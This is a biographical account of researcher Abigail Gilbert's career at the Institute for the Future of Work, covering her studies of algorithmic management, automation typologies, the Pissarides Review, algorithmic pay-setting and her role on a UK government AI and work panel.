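# Abigail Gilbert: career at the Institute for the Future of Work

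## Education, earlier research and the institute Gilbert joined

Abigail (Abby) Gilbert is a British researcher who works on artificial intelligence, job quality and algorithmic management (the use of software to allocate, monitor, assess or price people's work). She is co-executive director of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), an independent UK research and development institute that studies how new technologies change work and working lives.

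Gilbert was IFOW's principal researcher by May 2021, when the institute published *The Amazonian Era*, its study of algorithmic management. By July 2023, when IFOW published Gilbert's paper *Reframing Automation*, Gilbert was director of praxis (putting theory into practice). Gilbert became co-director in February 2024, a post IFOW now calls co-executive director, and joined the expert panel of a new government unit on AI and work in January 2026. Gilbert may have started in either of the first two posts earlier than the dates given here.

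Much less is on record about Gilbert's years before IFOW. The staff profile on IFOW's *About us* page gives Gilbert the title "Dr" and mentions earlier work as an academic and in policy. It omits the employers, the university, subject and year of the doctorate, and the date Gilbert joined the institute. Gilbert had the doctorate by July 2023, because IFOW was already using the title when it published *Reframing Automation* that month.

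The profile also lists Gilbert as a board member of the Work and Equalities Institute, a research centre at the University of Manchester. The centre's own list, *Our people*, does not name Gilbert in its steering group or any of its three advisory boards. That list may be old, since it opens with a change of managing director in December 2021. A board seat would not show that Gilbert had studied or taught at Manchester.

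In 2016 an Abigail Gilbert wrote *A common interest*, a study of English councils that hand land and buildings over to community groups, for the New Local Government Network, a think tank. Power to Change's *Steady progress for communities taking over local assets* names Abby Gilbert as a researcher there, and The MJ's *Abby Gilbert* page lists two articles on local government. The link between this author and IFOW's Gilbert is unconfirmed and rests on the shared name and IFOW's mention of earlier policy work.

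Anna Thomas, Christopher Pissarides and Naomi Climer founded the Institute for the Future of Work in about 2018. In February 2024, the institute said it had been founded "some five years ago" (IFOW, 2024). It grew out of the Future of Work Commission, a British inquiry into technology and employment, where Thomas was head of policy.

The World Economic Forum's *Anna Thomas* page describes Thomas as a former barrister who specialised in employment law and served as a counsel to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. That background is useful for an institute concerned with software at work, because employment and equality law limit how an employer may use a program's output. For example, a manager who dismisses someone because of a computer-generated score is still responsible for the dismissal.

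Pissarides, an economist at the London School of Economics, shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Economics for work on "search frictions" in the labour market. These are the time and money that employers with vacancies and people without jobs need to find each other, and they explain how a country can have many of both at once. On this view, a new machine's effect on employment depends on how many jobs it removes, how quickly employers create others, and how long displaced workers take to find and fill them. The Pissarides Review, IFOW's later research programme on technology, work and wellbeing, is named after him.

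Climer had been president of Sony Media Cloud Services and the first woman to be president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. She chaired IFOW until February 2024 and then stayed on as a trustee.

IFOW has remained small. It currently lists seven staff, including Gilbert, and lists Thomas separately as founding director. It also has eleven senior research fellows and more than forty research fellows, many of whom work at universities. Several senior fellows study the same problems as Gilbert. For example, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, leads a five-year project on algorithms at work, and Reuben Binns works on data protection and machine learning. IFOW also has three community researchers with ties to Grimsby, a port town in Lincolnshire. One of them has worked in warehouses.

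Warehouse work is a good example of algorithmic management. A worker might use a handheld scanner to collect items for customers' orders. The software picks the next item and sends the worker to the right shelf. The scan confirms the item and records the time, so the software can calculate how many items the worker collects in an hour, compare that rate with a target and alert a supervisor when it drops. The supervisor may still decide what to do about the alert, but by then the software has set the order of the tasks, measured the pace and selected whose performance the supervisor will look at.

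IFOW judges the quality of a job by a standard it calls good work, which covers pay as well as such things as autonomy, dignity and fair conditions. Two warehouses could pay the same wage and use the same scanners but differ a good deal by this standard. In one, workers can see how the software calculated their target rate, have a slow hour struck out if a blocked aisle caused it, and stop for a drink of water without penalty. In the other, they learn of the target only when they miss it. Neither a survey of wages nor a count of jobs lost to automation would show this difference.

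## Principal researcher: the 2021 study of algorithmic management

*The Amazonian Era*, Gilbert's main publication as principal researcher, came out on 13 May 2021. She and Thomas wrote it with Christopher Pissarides, Hana Al-Izzi, Catherine Miller and Emma Burnell. The report is about what happens to ordinary jobs when employers adopt the tools and habits of the gig economy, where firms such as Uber give people work by the task through an app. It focused on people who still had jobs but whose hours and pace now depended on software, whereas public worry about technology and jobs had mostly been about machines replacing people.

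Trust for London, a charitable foundation concerned with poverty in the city, and the Open Society Foundation funded the work. Trust for London also published a summary, which credits the report to IFOW and lists Gilbert and Thomas as authors.

According to Thomas (2021) in *IFOW Newsletter May 2021*, the research included interviews with frontline workers and technology developers, a new survey of members of the shopworkers' union Usdaw, and a review of a "worker platform marketplace" that had spread quickly during the pandemic. Interviewing developers as well as workers was sensible because developers can see what data the software collects and why, while a cashier or driver usually can't but can describe how it affects a working day.

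### Gigification

A gig platform divides work into small jobs and offers each one to whoever is available. It records how each job went and uses that record to make the next offer. Gigification is the spread of these practices into ordinary employment, where people have an employer and a contract. Gilbert and Thomas argue that it was happening because the platforms' methods had become products that any employer could download. A supermarket that would never have built its own system for dispatching workers could now buy one, and would get the platforms' idea of work with it.

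The study found that this idea of work includes only what an algorithm can count. Naomi Climer, then IFOW's co-chair, argued in *The Amazonion Era*, a trade article about the study in The People Space, that companies measure a person's work rate or location because these are easy to measure, and lose human contact and informal learning because they are not. For example, when a warehouse worker stops to show a new colleague how to lift a heavy box, the scanner records no work.

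Gilbert and Thomas also found that irregular shifts and competition between colleagues gave workers less of a sense of community at work. Developers told them that employers were experimenting with invasively gathered data "just because they can". Workers who wanted to understand or challenge a decision had no way to do so, did not know of one, or found that the one they had did not work.

Gilbert described some of the effects in *The New Frontier* (2021), the report of an inquiry by MPs and peers in the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work. Women were cancelling care responsibilities to take shifts at the last minute. Workers had stopped talking to each other so they could keep up the pace, and disabled workers were leaving or losing their jobs because they could not meet the standard. Setting the same target for everyone takes no account of the adjustments that a disabled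 worker may need, even though it looks fair.

Software can also take over part of a supervisor's job. Caitlín Doherty, another IFOW principal researcher, said in HR magazine's *Technology is dehumanising the retail sector* that retailers and logistics firms were using platform-style analytics to cut costs, and that this removed middle managers. The remaining staff had less control over their rotas and fewer posts to move up into. So gigification can worsen a job's prospects even where pay and contract stay the same.

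The pandemic sped all this up, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's online summary of *The Amazonian Era*. Digital tools let many white-collar staff work safely from home, while the jobs of many essential workers got worse.

IFOW revised the report on 9 November 2021, updating the references and changing the subtitle from *How algorithmic systems are eroding good work* to *The gigification of work*. Thomas's May newsletter had already advertised a festival session called "The Amazonian Era: Gigification of Work". The evidence is stronger for the trend described in the new subtitle than for the causal claim in the old one.

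### One case: the supermarket checkout

The People Space article retells the case of Virginia, who works on a supermarket checkout. Heat sensors at the end of each till count the customers waiting, and software turns the readings into reports on queue length. The system also records how fast Virginia scans. If her queue is too long, a manager calls her in to discuss her performance, and she may get fewer shifts if it does not improve. Virginia says the queues are long because there are too few cashiers. The manager answers that the system has already calculated the right number. Virginia can therefore change only her scanning speed, and the only way to raise it is to stop talking to customers.

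Queue length depends on how many customers arrive, how much they buy and how many tills are open, as well as on the cashier's speed, so a long queue doesn't show that a cashier is slow. Suppose 130 customers an hour come to four open tills, and each takes two minutes to serve. The four cashiers can serve 120 an hour between them, so the queues grow by ten people an hour although nobody is slacking. Unless the store opens a fifth till, each cashier must serve 32.5 customers an hour to keep up. That means saving about nine seconds per customer, roughly the time it takes to exchange a greeting and a remark about the weather. The sensors would register the faster scanning as an improvement without registering the lost conversation.

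Faster scanning might even make the shortage of cashiers permanent. If the staffing software works from recorded scanning speeds, every second Virginia saves lowers the number of cashiers it calculates the store needs, and the queues come back. That is a guess about this particular store, but a manager who treats the software's staffing figure as beyond dispute would have no way of finding out whether it is right.

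Judging by other testimony, Virginia's position is not unusual. James Bloodworth, a journalist who had worked undercover in low-paid jobs, told the parliamentary inquiry that managers said productivity targets were based on other workers' speeds. He and his colleagues could not check this, and could lose their jobs if they missed the targets. In *Understanding Technology and Automation* (2022), a policy statement to its annual conference, the union Usdaw complained that some managers relied entirely on automatic processes to decide whether staff were working hard enough.

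### What the survey can show

The study included a survey to gauge how often the software harms jobs, since individual cases show only how it can. Of the workers who responded, 49% "felt less fulfilled by their work following changes made in the last five years", and 55.7% felt less valued by their employer. Changes to their job over the same period had made 38% feel less valued by society. Trust for London's summary gives these percentages but not the number of respondents.

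"Changes" could mean a new scanner or scheduling app, but it could also mean a store closure, a new manager, a cut in hours or the pandemic, which fell within the five years. The 49% and 55.7% should therefore not be read as the share of workers whom algorithms had made unhappy. Usdaw's next survey, which over 3,300 members completed at the end of 2021, asked about technology directly. A third of respondents said that technology had significantly changed their job since the start of the pandemic. That is well below both earlier figures, although the two surveys cover different periods and their results are not directly comparable.

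How respondents were recruited is also a concern. The questionnaire was probably Usdaw's *Technology and Automation at Work Survey* (2020), an online form on the union's website. In the introduction, Usdaw told members that technology was "fundamentally changing the way people work" and that it would use the results to support its campaign. Members with a grievance had more reason than others to respond, and the introduction suggested a possible grievance to them. The form also offered a prize draw for a £100 gift voucher, which may have attracted some people with no strong views. Usdaw organises mainly in shops and warehouses, so its members don't represent the millions of workers across Britain whose lives Gilbert and Thomas said these practices were reshaping.

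The survey also relied on memory. It questioned workers only once, asking them to compare their job with how it had been up to five years earlier, and somebody who feels undervalued today may well remember the past as better than it was. To measure the software's effect, researchers would need to question the same workers before and after an employer installed it, or compare that employer's stores with similar stores that had not yet installed it. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how many workers would have become less fulfilled anyway.

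The figures still show that many of the shop and warehouse workers who answered thought their jobs had got worse, and that they did not simply tick every complaint on offer. The gap of almost 18 points between feeling less valued by employers and by society is what one might expect if respondents were separating the two, and it fits a period when the public was praising supermarket staff as key workers.

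Results on consultation vary even more from survey to survey. According to the parliamentary group, IFOW's survey data showed that 49% of Usdaw members thought more consultation would lead to better and more effective systems. In Usdaw's later survey, three-quarters said that better consultation would make technology more effective. Nine in ten workers in the same survey said their employer had not consulted them about new technology, while polling for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, found that 31% of workers agreed that staff at their workplace are consulted. All four results suggest a lack of consultation, but its size seems to depend heavily on the question and on who answers it.

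### Proposals for law and policy

Gilbert and Thomas made sixteen recommendations. The most ambitious was an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would make employers assess a system's effects on workers early and change it if they found harm. IFOW's Equality Task Force had already proposed the Act in a 2020 report, *Mind the Gap*, so the study mainly added evidence about working conditions.

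The parliamentary group set out a more detailed version of the proposal, with four parts that can be applied to Virginia's checkout. Before buying the sensors, the supermarket would have to identify who might be affected, including cashiers who scan slowly because of a disability. It would also analyse the risks, such as managers blaming cashiers for queues caused by understaffing. It would then have to act on what it found, for instance by reporting queue length for the whole store instead of for each cashier. Finally, it would keep checking after installation. According to the group, employers at the time had no duty to assess how such systems affected their workforce, and workers had to rely on challenging the harm afterwards.

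Other recommendations would have given workers more say. An Employment Bill would include "Day 1" digital rights, which apply from the first day in a job. Unions would be able to bargain collectively over algorithmic systems, and the government would repeal what Gilbert and Thomas called anti-union laws. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would lead a forum of regulators that would certify systems and set terms for their use.

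Two of the less eye-catching proposals would have helped fill gaps in the study's own evidence. Gilbert and Thomas wanted the Office for National Statistics to measure firms' adoption of automation and its effects on workers, starting with its Annual Business Survey. They also wanted the Health and Safety Executive to investigate incidents and publish research on the health risks of intensified work. Regular official data on which firms had adopted which tools would have let researchers compare workers at those firms with others, which was not possible with the Usdaw survey.

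Developers objected to one idea from the inquiry, a right for workers to a full explanation of any algorithmic system used on them. They feared it would expose their intellectual property and let workers game the system. The parliamentary group responded with a layered model, in which workers get a clear account of a system's purpose and effects and regulators can ask for the sensitive details. This deals fairly well with the worry about trade secrets but less well with gaming, since workers who know what the system measures can always adjust their work to score well. But Virginia was already doing that when she stopped talking to customers, and her employer wanted her to.

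### Reception

The Labour Party responded within a day. Angela Rayner, its deputy leader and newly appointed shadow secretary of state for the future of work, called for an Employment Bill that would cover "the use of algorithms to manage people", as the Institute for the Future of Work reported in *Angela Rayner MP, Shadow Secretary of State for the Future of Work* (2021). She blamed the spread of surveillance on the government's neglect of employment rights, but did not call for the Accountability for Algorithms Act in that statement.

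The parliamentary inquiry began on 18 May, five days after publication, and ran until July. The group said it set up the inquiry in response to *The Amazonian Era* and to public concern about AI and surveillance at work. Gilbert sat on the first panel with Bloodworth and Mary Towers of the TUC. Two of the inquiry's chairs, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Clive Lewis, cited the study's findings in an article for the Times. The final report, in November 2021, made the Accountability for Algorithms Act its first recommendation and listed Gilbert as head of research.

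This was an unusually quick success for a think-tank report, but not an independent endorsement. IFOW was the group's strategic research partner and, as the institute's *Launch of the APPG* shows, its secretariat. All-party groups are also informal bodies with no power to make policy. Davis's support does show that the proposal could appeal to a Conservative known for defending civil liberties. The government was less interested. The group said it was surprised that the National AI Strategy of September 2021 barely mentioned the automation of work.

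In a 2022 statement, Usdaw called for a legal right to collective consultation on new technology, which over 90% of the members it surveyed supported. It also wanted employers to carry out and publish equality impact assessments, a narrower duty than the one in the proposed act.

Fewer responses from employers are on record. Paddy Hull, Unilever's vice-president for the future of work, told The People Space that talk about technology had come too much from "a concern and fear angle". He said Unilever was helping every employee plan which skills to develop, and that it got far better results when it involved employee representatives and unions. This is close to what Gilbert and Thomas recommended, but Hull was describing his own company's practice and did not address how employers use software to set pace or shifts.

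Trust for London continued to fund the campaign. Its *Institute for the Future of Work* page lists a £150,000 grant for 2022 to 2025, partly to argue for the Accountability for Algorithms Act. The foundation says the work won cross-party support and influenced government papers on regulating AI, but does not name the papers. The foundation's *What we fund* lists a further £150,000 for 2025 to 2028 to give more London workers a voice on technology and AI.

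## Director of praxis: automation research and the Pissarides Review

There seems to be no public job description for IFOW's director of praxis, but Gilbert's work in 2023 suggests that the job was to take research to the employers, unions and officials who might use it, and sometimes to write instructions for them. In March, Gilbert and three colleagues published a procedure for employers to check software before using it to manage staff. Gilbert's paper on automation followed on 17 July, the earliest firm date for the director's title. In September, Gilbert helped present a survey of employers to a policy audience. The Institute for the Future of Work's *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics* (2023), a briefing on that survey, lists Gilbert as the contact for anyone with a professional or research interest in how automation affects work.

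The paper and the survey were part of the Pissarides Review. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) describes Gilbert as the Review's former programme director but gives no dates.

### A procedure for employers

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, published in March 2023, is guidance on involving workers when a firm designs, buys or installs software that manages people. Gilbert is the first of its four named authors, who include Thomas. The Information Commissioner's Office supported the work with a grant. Its steps resemble the duties in the proposed Accountability for Algorithms Act, but an employer could follow them without waiting for Parliament to pass the Act.

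The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a government-hosted case study with the same name as the procedure, describes how the procedure begins. For example, a home-care company that wanted software to plan its carers' visits would first ask the supplier how the software works. It would record the answers and its own plans for using the software, then use these to decide whether the risks justify a full assessment.

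If they do, the company works with its carers and their representatives to consider how the software might affect the ten dimensions of good work in IFOW's charter. They might notice, for example, that the software allows no travel time between two visits. The company then changes the software, or the way it uses it, and documents the change. Once the software is running, a forum of managers and staff watches for unexpected effects, and carers can challenge decisions there.

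The procedure depends heavily on its first step. The Institute for the Future of Work accepts that employers can only assess what suppliers are willing to disclose, and hopes that buyers who ask hard questions will change the market. The procedure also relies on technical audits that workers can scrutinise, but the guidance does not specify how to choose a good auditor. Because the procedure is voluntary, the employers most likely to use it are probably those that already listen to their staff.

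David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, called the guidance "a major policy breakthrough". IFOW traces the method to its 2020 report *Mind the Gap*, and Gilbert's reference list names both Leslie and Gilbert among its authors, so Leslie was not a complete outsider. The list also shows that Gilbert was working with the institute by 2020. The case study doesn't describe any employer's experience of the procedure, so it is hard to say how well it works.

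Gilbert, Thomas and Brewin (2024) published a version of the procedure for union representatives in June 2024, after Gilbert had become co-director. They adapted it for the TUC in *GWAIA* and published it with guidance on its legal basis and its use in collective bargaining. A union can use this version to propose an assessment if the employer does not.

### *Reframing Automation*

Researchers usually estimate a job's risk from automation by dividing the job into tasks and working out what share technology could do. If software could do 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks and 10% of a plumber's, the bookkeeper's job would count as more exposed. Gilbert agrees that the method is important, and large datasets let researchers apply it to a whole economy. But it assumes that the technology can do the tasks well, that employers will inevitably adopt it for that purpose, and that the main effect will be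 on the number of jobs, although a job with a low score might survive and still become much worse or much better.

Gilbert credits Thomas with the idea that automation needed "reframing". The paper adds a model with six types of automation, one of which has two forms.

Displacement is the familiar type, in which technology takes over people's tasks and employers need fewer workers, as when a chatbot replaces customer service staff. Displaced workers from the middle of the pay scale can also hold down wages in lower-paid jobs by competing for them. Fear of displacement can damage people's wellbeing even before any jobs are lost.

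Creation means new jobs with technology at their core, such as data analyst. Gilbert doubts that these jobs will make up for displacement in any simple way. The economist David Autor found that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But research on the period since 1980 found that the new work was mostly in high-paid professions and low-paid services, so it added few middle-paid jobs.

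Augmentation changes the skills a job needs, and its effects depend on how much discretion the worker keeps. A radiographer who uses AI to help judge whether a growth is cancerous keeps a high degree of discretion. Gilbert wants innovators to aim for this kind of augmentation. The main risk is unequal access, since developers more often design such tools for people who already have good pay and education.

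A taxi driver who follows an app's route has little discretion and no longer needs to know the city. The employer can hire less experienced people for less money, and experienced workers no longer get to use their skills. Gilbert's most topical example was the Hollywood screenwriters' dispute, which was still going on at the time. Writers earn more for a first draft than for editing one, so a studio that has AI write the draft leaves them with the lower-paid part of the job.

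Intensification means fitting more tasks into the working day. Gilbert gives the example of software that sets a worker a task rate of 95%, leaving 5% for rest, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Workers have less control over their pace, and some risk their safety to keep up.

Telepresence lets people work at a distance, as when a civil servant works from home or a technician in Vietnam steers a robot in an American warehouse. It may save a long commute, but it also lets firms move work to places with lower wages and extend surveillance into people's homes.

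Matching uses software to pair people with jobs or tasks, as in recruitment tools and ride-hailing apps. Because the software learns from past data, it can repeat past discrimination. It can also offer workers different rates for the same task, and makes it easier for firms to use contractors who must supply their own car or laptop.

#### The model applied to a call centre

Suppose nine people in a call centre each take 40 simple three-minute calls and 20 difficult 12-minute calls a day, which fills six hours. If a chatbot takes over the simple calls, a third of the work disappears and six people can do the rest. A task-based forecast would predict the loss of three jobs quite well, but it would not show that the remaining six people now take 30 difficult calls a day instead of 20, with no easy ones in between.

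Gilbert also warns that managers may overestimate how much labour a new tool will save. If this company expected the chatbot to handle some of the difficult calls as well, and kept only five people, each would have 36 difficult calls to take, which would add 72 minutes' work a day.

The other types could appear in the same call centre. A program might find the customer's records and leave the answer to the worker, or it might dictate the answer word for word. The company might let people work from home, use software to match callers with staff, and create a job correcting the chatbot's mistakes.

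Gilbert separated the types to find more places to intervene. People make choices when they design, develop and deploy a technology. In the call centre, the developer decides whether workers can depart from the script, and the employer decides whether to use the time saved for longer calls or to cut staff. A union can bargain over the number of calls, and government can require an assessment before the system goes live. Gilbert left detailed policy choices to later work in the Review.

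The model does not estimate how many workers each type affects or how large the effects are, and Gilbert writes that low-discretion augmentation is difficult to detect in labour-market data. The boundaries between types are also blurred, and economists had not agreed on a meaningful distinction between augmentation and intensification, partly because they lacked good data from firms. Gilbert calls the model a heuristic and does not claim that it covers every effect. The model dates from 2023, and its main examples of generative AI are the screenwriters and the new job of prompt engineer.

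### The Pissarides Review and its survey of firms

*Reframing Automation* was groundwork for the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of how automation affects work and wellbeing in the UK. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, funded the £1.8 million programme. Christopher Pissarides led it, and IFOW ran it with Imperial College London and Warwick Business School. Its steering group included people from the TUC, the Institute of Directors and the Bank of England.

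The researchers worked at three levels. One group looked at regions and the economy as a whole, using data that included tens of millions of job adverts. James Hayton, a professor at Warwick Business School, led the work on firms. Jolene Skordis of University College London and Magdalena Soffia of IFOW led the research on individuals, which included a survey of over 5,000 employees. Pissarides's theory of frictions connected the three levels. The researchers wanted to learn how a lack of information, skills or suitable work nearby keeps people from moving into better jobs.

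Hayton's survey filled part of the gap in firm-level data that Gilbert had complained about. For *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*, Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues (2023) surveyed senior executives at 1,012 firms with at least 20 employees. Gilbert was not an author but discussed the results at the London launch on 20 September 2023. *Launch of major report* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2023) lists the other panellists as Sana Khareghani, a former head of the government's Office for AI, and Thomas.

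About 79% of the executives said their firm had introduced AI, robots or other automated equipment for a physical task in the past three years, and the same share said so for a cognitive task. The Institute for the Future of Work took this to mean that around 80% of UK firms had adopted such technology. That claim is too strong, because Hayton and colleagues deliberately oversampled large firms to be sure of finding enough adopters. Firms with 500 or more employees made up 5% of the list the researchers sampled from but over a third of the respondents. The oversampling matters most for physical tasks, since firm size made no significant difference to adoption for cognitive ones.

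Among the 864 firms that had adopted something, the reported effects were positive on balance:

| Effect of the technology | Share of adopting firms |
|---|---|
| Created new positions | 78% |
| Eliminated positions | 55% |
| Increased the need for new skills | 83% |
| Reduced the need for some skills | 54% |
| Expected to improve job quality | 69% |
| Expected to reduce job quality | 5% |

The first two percentages differ from the published 66.6% and 47.2% because Hayton and colleagues appear to have divided by all 1,012 firms instead of the 864 adopters. Dividing by the adopters raises both figures and leaves the balance positive.

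These figures, however, count firms rather than jobs. If nine firms each add two posts and a tenth cuts 50, nine out of ten report an increase while 32 jobs disappear. The survey asked executives about the overall effect on positions, and the average answer fell about halfway between "no change" and "a few more". Without headcounts, these answers cannot show whether total employment rose. The job quality figures are executives' opinions of other people's jobs, and are partly forecasts.

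The survey's date is also unclear. The Institute for the Future of Work dates it to the first months of 2023, but also to a few weeks before the public release of ChatGPT, which was in November 2022. Either way, most of the three years executives described came before generative AI was widely used.

#### The regional condition

The positive findings depended on a region's "innovation readiness", which Hayton and colleagues scored by combining the education and skills of the workforce with internet and mobile coverage. In high-readiness regions, executives with a more favourable view of the technology tended to report better effects on job quality, but in low-readiness regions they tended to report worse ones. A favourable view was associated with net job creation only in high-readiness regions.

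The Institute for the Future of Work concluded that adopting AI in low-readiness regions was likely to be "particularly detrimental to job quality". The survey gives some reason to worry about this but does not test it directly. The analysis covered only firms that had already adopted the technology and compared their executives' opinions of it, so it cannot show what would have happened to job quality without adoption. It also placed each firm in the county of its main business, so a retailer based in London would get London's score even if most of its warehouse staff worked in Lincolnshire.

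Firms that trained, informed and consulted their staff also tended to view the technology more favourably and to report better effects on jobs and skills. This supports the case Gilbert was making to employers for involving workers, although well-run firms may simply be better at both involving workers and introducing technology.

Liu and Hayton (2024) followed up with case studies in *Firm-level adoption of AI and automation technologies*, and Gilbert and Thomas wrote the briefing note on these for policymakers. Technology commonly replaced some tasks in these firms, but usually alongside other types of automation from Gilbert's model. This supports Gilbert's case against looking at replacement alone.

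### The final report

The Review ended with *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing*, which the Institute for the Future of Work published in January 2025. Gilbert wrote its opening policy chapter with Thomas, Oliver Nash and Kester Brewin. They propose a new model of automation with three levels: the individual, the firm and the wider innovation system. Gilbert's types of automation, now numbering seven, form the framework for the firm level. Pissarides credits Thomas with leading the work on the whole model.

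At the individual level, the model adds "capabilities" to the usual analysis of tasks. The term, from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, refers to what people have a real opportunity to do and become. For instance, a worker may have the skill to redesign a process but lack the capability if the software permits only one method.

The Review found that automation was spreading quickly but very unevenly between regions and industries, and that most small and medium-sized firms were not ready to govern it. Employers increasingly advertised for people with both technical and social skills. The researchers expected regional inequalities to deepen without more investment in education and connectivity.

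They also found that new technology does not necessarily remove dull, dirty and dangerous work. It often made work more routine and more intense, with less room for discretion, and workers consistently associated the technology with anxiety and insecurity. The executives gave Hayton a much more positive account. Both accounts can be true, since someone can have a better job and still worry about losing it. But workers are better placed than executives to judge their own jobs, so their answers deserve more weight on job quality.

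The recommendations included a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government, with a dedicated minister. The Institute for the Future of Work explains that automation affects skills, health, productivity and regional inequality at once, while separate departments deal with each. A central unit could collect evidence across all these areas and respond earlier.

Hundreds of people attended the closing conference in late January 2025, at the Shard in London or at linked events in Cornwall, Manchester, Cardiff and Edinburgh, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *IFOW February 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Patrick Vallance, the science minister, gave the keynote speech, which the institute published in full as *Lord Patrick Vallance Speech at Pissarides Review Final Conference*. He called the report "crucial and authoritative" and promised to consult on making employers negotiate with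 staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. He did not mention the proposed unit, but the government set up a similar one a year later.

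## Co-executive director and government adviser

Gilbert had been co-director of IFOW for almost a year when the Pissarides Review ended. Gilbert's title later changed to co-executive director, but the job does not seem to have changed. IFOW still listed Gilbert in the post in September 2026, and no later move is on record.

IFOW's *The team* lists Gilbert's main duty as ensuring that research programmes "inform and deliver our strategic impact objectives". That probably means planning studies around the people who could use them. If a study of scheduling software were meant to help unions bargain, for example, IFOW would need to ask early on what negotiators want to know. The duty seems close to Gilbert's work as director of praxis, but it covers all the institute's research. In early 2026 that research included three more papers from the Pissarides Review and a project on motivation among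 young people from low-income backgrounds, according to IFOW's *February Newsletter* (2026).

IFOW does not explain how Gilbert and Thomas divide the leadership. Thomas was "founding co-director" in early 2026 but "founding director" by September, when IFOW listed Thomas with the board and Gilbert with the staff. Thomas seems to do more of the public speaking. The line-up for IFOW's May conference, *Making the Future Work*, listed Thomas on a panel about adopting AI and did not include Gilbert. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Thomas giving evidence to MPs in July.

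IFOW lists only one other current post for Gilbert, a board seat at Manchester's Work and Equalities Institute, but this is unconfirmed. A link between her and Digit, a research centre on digital technology at work, is also unconfirmed. IFOW mentions Digit only as an affiliation of Hong Yu Liu, an IFOW research fellow.

### When an algorithm sets the pay

The 2021 study was mostly about software that controls working hours and pace. In July 2025, Gilbert and Jo Marriott, IFOW's head of partnerships, wrote about software that sets pay in *Not just a matter of Oasis tickets*, an article for Trust for London. The article begins with dynamic pricing, in which a seller changes a price as demand changes. This had annoyed many people who tried to buy tickets for the rock band Oasis, and Gilbert and Marriott ask readers to imagine their earnings being set the same way.

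When passengers outnumber drivers, Uber's app raises fares to bring more drivers onto the road. Uber says that demand alone determines these "surge" prices. Gilbert and Marriott object that drivers cannot see how the app sets a price and have no way to contest it. They add that such systems often use personal profiles and have reproduced racial and geographical inequalities.

They also write that gig workers' unpredictable earnings often average out below the minimum wage. Whether earnings fall below it can depend on whether time spent waiting for a job counts as work. Suppose a driver is logged in for eight hours, carries passengers for five of them and makes £90 after costs. That is £18 an hour for the driving but £11.25 an hour for the whole shift, and the adult minimum wage at the time was £12.21. Gilbert and Marriott do not say how many workers fall below the minimum or which hours they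 count.

Their larger argument concerns how governments regulate markets. The International Labour Organization's Declaration of Philadelphia includes the principle that "labour is not a commodity", and Gilbert and Marriott think platforms are undermining it by presenting themselves as neutral brokers between buyers and sellers. Such platforms set the price, allocate the work and monitor performance, but avoid an employer's responsibilities.

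Gilbert and Marriott attribute the lack of debate about this partly to competition law. They draw on Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, who has argued that Chicago School economists narrowed the law's focus to consumer prices. If two food delivery apps wanted to merge, for example, a regulator with this focus would ask whether meals would become more expensive, but might not ask what would happen to couriers who could no longer leave one app for the other.

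#### Could it spread to ordinary jobs?

Gilbert and Marriott accept that dynamic pricing of earnings seems to be limited to the gig economy for now, but they worry that algorithmic management makes it possible elsewhere. A home-care company whose software predicts exactly when it will need carers no longer has to employ them for a full day. It can offer each visit separately to self-employed carers and vary the pay. It might pay £14 for an early visit on a Sunday and £9 for a more convenient one, or learn that a particular carer always accepts £9.

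The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain told IFOW that dynamic pricing was causing anxiety, financial instability and burnout. Gilbert and Marriott write that the business models behind it are spreading into care, logistics and cleaning. They also cite an OECD survey in which 90% of American workplaces used some form of digital monitoring. But a firm that monitors its staff may be a long way from changing their pay from hour to hour, and the figure is for the United States. The article makes a good case that the technology would allow such a change, but a weaker case that ordinary employers are about to make it.

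Uber's defence of surge pricing has some merit. With fixed fares, people could wait a long time for a car on a wet Saturday night while drivers stayed at home. Drivers who can choose their hours may earn well at busy times, although a surge can end before they reach it because other drivers have gone there too. Consumer Scotland also offered a partial counterargument in *Dynamic pricing* (2024). It thought dynamic pricing was unlikely to be "unambiguously 'bad' for consumers" and expected the balance of benefits and harms to vary between markets. But it was writing about what customers pay, and people can usually put off buying a concert ticket more easily than earning the rent. Neither argument justifies hiding the pricing method from drivers.

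Gilbert and Marriott wanted a wider debate about how far market logic should apply to workers. In the meantime, they hoped an expected AI bill would make firms assess the risks and effects of AI at work. These assessments resemble the ones Gilbert had been recommending since 2021. Gilbert and Marriott also cited IFOW research showing that firms that consider a technology's effects before adopting it can improve both productivity and jobs.

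Gilbert seems to have made few public statements in 2026. IFOW's February newsletter links to an interview with Gilbert that accompanied an Association of Chartered Certified Accountants report on accountants' careers.

### The government's expert panel

On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which would monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs and advise on when new policies were needed. *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) reported that the Unit was based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) but would coordinate work with the Treasury and the departments for business, education, and work and pensions. The government also announced AI training for every adult. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government's new AI and Future of Work Unit*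 says the training scheme costs £27 million and some sessions take about 20 minutes.

Gilbert joined the expert panel that supports the Unit. Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026) names five members:

- Daniel Susskind, an economist who writes about technology and work
- Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge
- Abigail Gilbert of IFOW
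- Naomi Weir of the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers
- Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, of which Bectu is part

The panel may have had other members, since Bectu introduces the names with "members include". Its job was to offer strategic insight, support work with outside organisations and help the Unit deliver its programme. Thomas described the panel in the February newsletter as "overseeing the work of the Unit", but its official role was advisory. No available record shows that Gilbert or the other members had a vote on the Unit's decisions.

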